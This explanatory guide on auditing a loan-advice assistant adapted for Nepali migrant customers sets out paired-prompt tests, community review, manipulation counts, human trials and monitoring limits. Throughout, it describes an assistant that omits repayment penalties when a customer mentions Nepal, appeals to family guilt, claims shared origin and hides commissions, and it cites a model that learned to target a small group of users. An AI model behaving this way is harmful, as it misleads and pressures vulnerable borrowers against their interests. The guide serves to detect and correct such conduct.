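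Further tests could strengthen or weaken the suspicion. If the cue increases omissions of facts that would put customers off the loan, but not of facts that wouldn't, the pattern fits the lender's interest. If the same answers also appeal to family duty, they put pressure on customers while withholding a reason to refuse. If the provider sees these results and doesn't change the assistant, the provider can no longer call the omissions an accident. Whatever the cause, the provider should correct both these omissions and the 24 that occurred without the cue.

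If the auditor had found no difference, that would not have cleared the assistant either, because a system that shames every customer equally passes a paired-prompt test.

### Which cues and which comparison?

Because different cues can give different results, the auditor should repeat the test with Nepali names, questions in Nepali and mentions of Dashain. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* measured a similar difference by giving eight models 600 questions about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. The models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% when answering in English as a "native speaker" of one of 12 other languages, and 28.8% when working in those languages. An auditor who tested only with personas would have found about a third of the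 change.

The experiment gave the persona to the model, not the user, so its figures don't show what happens when Bikash says he is Nepali. They also don't show which answers real speakers would prefer. The researchers did guard against translation errors by making 32 candidate translations of each question, translating them back into English and keeping one that stayed close to the original. The main pattern remained when they repeated the analysis with only the closest translations. An auditor should also have a Nepali speaker read the questions, because a translation can match the original when translated back into English and still sound rude in Nepali.

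A question without a cue is not culturally neutral. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) used AI agents to set up conversations in 12 countries and in no named country, then scored 13 models from 1 to 10 for six kinds of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when the scenario named no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries. However, each average without a country came from only nine conversations. Part of the gap may also reflect the subject of the conversation, because the agents wrote new scenarios for each setting and those without a country tended to be about American party politics. The auditor can avoid this problem by keeping the question the same and comparing the Nepali cue with Filipino, Indian and British cues as well as with no cue.

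### Step 3: Ask members of the community to mark the differences

Some differences between the answers are improvements that outsiders may not recognise. The auditor therefore gives pairs of answers to people who know the community and asks them to mark each difference as a change in form, a justified change in advice or a change in substance.

| Difference when the customer mentions Nepal | Likely mark |
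|---|---|
| The assistant uses a respectful form of address | Form |
| It adds that a transfer to Nepal takes two working days | Justified advice |
| It leaves out the penalty for missed payments | Changed substance |
| It suggests asking his father before he signs | Disputed |

It helps to separate finding a difference from judging it. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), a study of how models adapt maths problems to other cultures, annotators recorded only observable changes, not whether they were appropriate. Two annotators agreed on 91% of 966 items, with a kappa of 0.859 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed most on Bengali, though neither was proficient in it. They were applying the same rules consistently, which is enough to record that a penalty is missing but not to decide whether a Bengali sentence sounds insulting.

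The auditor needs both local experts, such as Nepali debt advisers, and ordinary customers to make the judgements. She also needs people who disagree with the customs the assistant refers to, such as a man who has stopped sending money home or a woman whose brothers control her wages. A panel chosen by community leaders might approve every appeal to family duty.

Recruiting such people is difficult. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a study of sexist comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic whose researchers first selected annotators by where they lived. Some judgements differed greatly from the rest, and one annotator turned out to have a different nationality. The researchers then required nationality, country of birth and current residence all to match the dialect. That rule suits a study of how people in Morocco judge Moroccan comments, but it would exclude every Nepali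 worker in Qatar from an audit of an app made for them. An auditor who treats an unusual judgement as a sign of the wrong background could also remove dissenters.

### When reviewers disagree

Even carefully matched annotators can disagree. In one of the three dialect groups in that study, the share of comments each annotator labelled as sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3%. Each group had only two men and one woman, aged 20 to 31, so two young people were enough to form a majority.

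Ayad and her colleagues asked 60 annotators, five in each of 12 countries, whether the AI in a short text had shown a certain behaviour. In one text, a user believed in *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness. The AI rejected that explanation but helped the user keep a log for a doctor, and annotators had to decide whether this still encouraged the belief. Of 11 such questions, only one got the same majority answer in every country, and four got opposite answers. Ayad and her colleagues take this as evidence of cultural differences. Some of the disagreement may be cultural, but three people could decide a country's answer, and each country had texts written for its own setting.

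More reviewers make such results easier to interpret. *CultureConverse* (2026) is a system that simulates conversations in East and Southeast Asia. To test it, 42 annotators matched to the regions scored 1,250 conversations, with three independent scores for each item. The researchers also matched annotators to particular language or demographic communities where they could.

The auditor should keep every reviewer's mark and reason instead of reporting only the majority. Suppose seven reviewers think the advice to ask his father is helpful, and three women say it would give their relatives control of their money. Reporting only the vote would leave out the women's objection, which the assistant could address by asking whether the customer wants to consult anyone. The auditor doesn't need a vote to establish that the penalty is missing. If one reviewer can explain how knowing about the penalty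 would change her decision, that is a good reason to count it as material, even if the others would have borrowed anyway.

### Step 4: Count false membership, guilt and hidden interests

For this step, the auditor needs whole conversations in which customers refuse, ask for time or mention money problems. Single questions are not enough, because Bikash's assistant appealed to his guilt only after he hesitated. The auditor counts how many conversations contain each of three faults.

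- The assistant says or implies that it shares the customer's origin, family life or faith.
- It suggests that he will fail his relatives, his community or God if he refuses the offer.
- It recommends a product without saying who earns money from it.

The definitions need to be this specific. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models, starting from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. A language model then searched for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies by models not instructed to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 comments people had written on the same posts.

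The audit shows that models argue and encourage almost constantly, but much of this is rational persuasion rather than manipulation. The most common technique was appealing to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, and giving evidence also counted as a technique. A long reply has more room for such techniques than a short comment. People made more appeals to negative emotions than the models did, and only people made threats.

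Poungpeth and colleagues' comparisons are more useful than their total. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health but 19.6% overall, so an auditor should compare conversations about the same subject. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that invited users to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. An auditor could check whether the loan assistant also stops inviting customers to reflect when it has information that they are Nepali.

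Simulated customers let the auditor test thousands of conversations without putting anyone in debt. But Poungpeth and colleagues warn that their simulated users may resemble people from certain parts of the world, and that their lists of user behaviour and persuasive techniques may be biased towards Western communication. A model that plays a Nepali worker may be too direct, or too easily shamed. The choice of simulator can also raise the number of faults found. Ayad and colleagues favoured simulators that drew out more bad behaviour, which suits finding faults but not estimating how many customers will encounter them. The auditor should base some simulated customers on real conversations and have Nepali speakers check whether they are believable.

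Even human raters can find it hard to agree on what they are counting. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for manipulative patterns in 24 texts from language models. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.63 for policing the user's tone but only 0.11 for sycophancy. They marked sycophancy in almost every text, which makes chance agreement very likely, so kappa can be low even if they usually agreed. For example, two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of texts at random will agree on 82% of them. Raters with the same "yes" rate who agree on 84% have a kappa of just 0.11. The auditor should therefore publish the raw counts alongside kappa.

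Cultural differences also make manipulation harder to detect. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested tools that warn users about manipulative chatbots, notes that what seems like manipulative flattery in American English may be ordinary politeness elsewhere. A detector developed in the United States might flag the respectful form of address that Bikash expects and miss a subtle question about what his neighbours will think.

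### Can a language model do the counting?

An auditor with 50,000 conversations will probably want a language model to search them. *CultureManip* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised manipulation in four languages. For each language, two native speakers marked which of 100 short film dialogues contained manipulation, and the model did the same. The last column of the table is calculated from the preprint's figures.

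| Language | The two people agreed | The model agreed with them | Model's agreement where the people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 48% | 77% |
| Spanish | 76% | 41% | 54% |
| Chinese | 50% | 28% | 56% |
| Tagalog | 37% | 20% | 54% |

The preprint concludes that the model disagreed with the annotators on 80% of the Tagalog dialogues, but the average disagreement can't be that high. The two annotators gave opposite answers to 63% of those dialogues, and since the only possible answers were yes and no, the model must have agreed with one of them each time. Its average agreement with the two was therefore at least half of 63%, or 31.5%, so its average disagreement was at most 68.5%.

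The 20% figure is more likely the share of dialogues on which all three agreed. If so, when the two people agreed, the model's answer matched theirs in 77% of the English cases and 54% to 56% of the cases in the other languages. The model still did best in English, but the figures no longer decline steadily towards Tagalog.

The test has other weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, the dialogues came from films, and a Tagalog annotator complained that the translation was poor. People also had trouble with the task, so a model's low score is partly due to the lack of an agreed answer.

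Newer, larger studies don't show how well a current model can recognise manipulation by a chatbot in Nepali. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 conversations, but it covered only two languages and relied on an AI judge for scoring. Ayad and colleagues compared four recent models with their 60 annotators, but entirely in English. Gemini 3 Flash matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. The models tended to give the same typical verdict whatever the country, and they did best in countries whose annotators agreed with one another, such as Nigeria.

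An inaccurate judge can show a difference between languages that doesn't exist. Suppose the assistant omits the penalty in 6% of answers in both English and Nepali. The judge flags every omission but also wrongly flags 10% of the Nepali answers that include the penalty. It will then flag 6% of English answers and 15.4% of Nepali ones (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.10). To catch this, Nepali speakers should check separate random samples of passed and flagged answers in each language.

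### Step 5: Measure the effects on people

Counting manipulative cues in a model's output can't replace an experiment with people. In the DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, how often a model used such cues did not consistently predict how effectively it manipulated people.

The auditor should randomly assign people to an adapted or an unadapted version, both in Nepali. A third group could use an English version, which would show how much the language alone helps.

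Right after people talk to the assistant about the loan, the tester asks them to state the total repayment and the penalty in their own words. She records who borrows. Some months later, when borrowers have made several payments, she asks whether they would take the loan again. She then tells them anything the assistant left out and repeats the question, because borrowers who still don't know about the commission can't take it into account in their first answer.

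Regret is an imperfect measure because people defend their past decisions, and a sound loan can turn out badly if the borrower loses his job. Comparing groups helps because bad luck should affect both equally. The auditor should count borrowers who regret the loan as a share of everyone in the group, including those who refused it. If she looked only at borrowers, the adapted version might seem harmless just because it had attracted many people who could easily afford the loan.

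She also needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 10% to 15%. She should not give real customers a version that has failed the earlier steps, but she can test it on volunteers with an imaginary loan and explain everything afterwards.

### Effects that take more than one session

Bikash uses his app every month, and influence may build up slowly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot started afresh each day for some people, while for others it received summaries of the earlier conversations or a description of the person based on a long questionnaire.

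Most changes over the week had little to do with personalisation. In all three groups, people came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. They also felt closer to it, by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale. Personalisation made no clear difference to closeness, how intimate people found the conversations or whether they regretted sharing information. It also didn't make them accept more impossible suggestions, such as extending a wifi signal with a paperclip.

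The length of a test matters because early effects can shrink. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire on a seven-point scale. Over the next four days the gap narrowed, especially for the questionnaire group. From the first day alone, researchers would have concluded that personalisation makes people less willing to follow advice. But the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions about how to personalise may have caused the difference, rather than any knowledge of the user.

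People's behavior also differed from what they reported. Disclosures of personal details increased faster in the memory group, but its members didn't rate their conversations as any deeper. This result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for the number of comparisons, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that an auditor should examine conversations as well as questionnaires.

The study offers only limited reassurance about Bikash's assistant. It tested the use of personal information, not cultural adaptation, and its chatbot wasn't selling loans. The researchers told the chatbot to use what people had stated and not to guess anything else about them. They asked about regret only once, right after the fifth session, and they asked about sharing information rather than acting on advice. They chose a sample size to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could easily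 have missed smaller ones. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't separate the chatbot's effect over time from people getting used to the same questions.

Before their main study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and read the conversations. They found that the model sometimes made discussions more emotional, so they changed its instructions. An auditor could take the same precaution to find an unexpected appeal to shame before hundreds of people see it.

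### Step 6: Monitor real conversations and set limits

Real customers mention subjects that testers didn't think of, and the provider may change the model after the audit. The auditor should therefore repeat the paired-prompt tests after every update and have reviewers read a random sample of conversations each month. She can add conversations that ended in a complaint, but must keep them separate from the random sample when calculating rates. If she uses an automated detector, she should keep checking it against human judgements. *AI Watchdog* warns that a detector's results on the data used to choose it can overstate how well it works in practice.

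The sample has to be large enough to catch rare faults. If reviewers read 300 random conversations and find no appeals to shame, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. A common rule of thumb is that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is three divided by the number of conversations. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, they would have to read about 3,000 conversations without finding a case.

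Monitoring can harm customers because conversations about money reveal debts, family quarrels and problems with residence permits. The provider should tell customers that people may read a sample of conversations. It should also remove names and account numbers, restrict and log access, and delete the text after a fixed period. It should never share conversations with employers or immigration officials unless the law compels it to. A reviewer from a small community may still recognise a customer from the story alone, so reviewers should work on conversations from other towns where possible. The provider can compare groups using the language of the conversation or information that volunteers offer for the purpose. It should not build a database of everyone's religion just to check for bias.

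The auditor and the provider should agree in advance on what results would make them withdraw an adaptation. Otherwise, a provider that is earning commission can delay withdrawing it by asking for more tests. The limits below are examples, and the right numbers depend on how much harm a fault can do.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed claim that the assistant is Nepali or shares a customer's faith | Remove the persona the same day |
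| A cue raises omissions of a material fact, and the whole 95% interval lies above 2 points | Stop using the cue in loan conversations |
| Appeals to guilt or shame in more than 1 in 1,000 loan conversations | Stop offering loans through the assistant |
| The adapted version raises regretted loans by 5 points or more | Withdraw it and contact the borrowers |

In the numerical example, the lower end of the interval was 4.8 points, so the provider would have to stop using the cue. Bikash would still get his answers in Nepali. The fault was in the sales pitch, and withdrawing the whole service would also take away a useful translation.

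If a limit applies only when a difference is statistically significant, providers benefit from small tests. Had the auditor collected just 50 answers of each kind and found 3 and 7 omissions, the interval would run from about −4 to 20 points. The provider could truthfully report no significant difference, even though the data would be compatible with a difference of about 20 points. To keep an adaptation, the provider should also have to show that the upper end of the interval is acceptably low.

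### What outsiders cannot see

A journalist or a migrants' association can do only part of this procedure. They can open accounts and run paired-prompt tests, and the Oversight Board's researchers tested models by sending them requests directly. But outsiders usually can't read the system prompt, find out what the company rewarded in training or see whether it earns a commission. They also can't see which customers received which version, how many borrowed or how many later missed a payment. If the assistant is updated between tests, they may mistake the effect of the update for the effect of a cue.

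Accounts made for testing have no history, so they won't reveal what the assistant does once it has a year of memories about a customer. They may also miss treatment that only a few customers receive. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target users who made up 2% of the total. If an assistant targeted 2% of its customers, 100 test accounts resembling a random sample of customers would have a 13% chance of including none of the targeted kind (0.98^100). If the accounts were all copies of one invented customer, every one of them could miss the problem.

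Customers can help by donating their conversations. Donors are likely to be the angriest or most confident customers, so their conversations can't show how common a fault is, but they can prove that it happens. Two friends who asked about the same loan can also compare what the assistant told them.

Outsiders can run some tests only with the provider's cooperation or a regulator's powers. They would benefit most from a private copy of the assistant exactly as customers use it, including its system prompt and safety filters, with a dated list of changes. They would also need totals for loans, missed payments and complaints by language, with very small groups combined so that nobody can identify a customer. With these totals, a migrants' association could check whether Nepali speakers miss more payments than other customers on the same type of loan, without reading anyone's messages.
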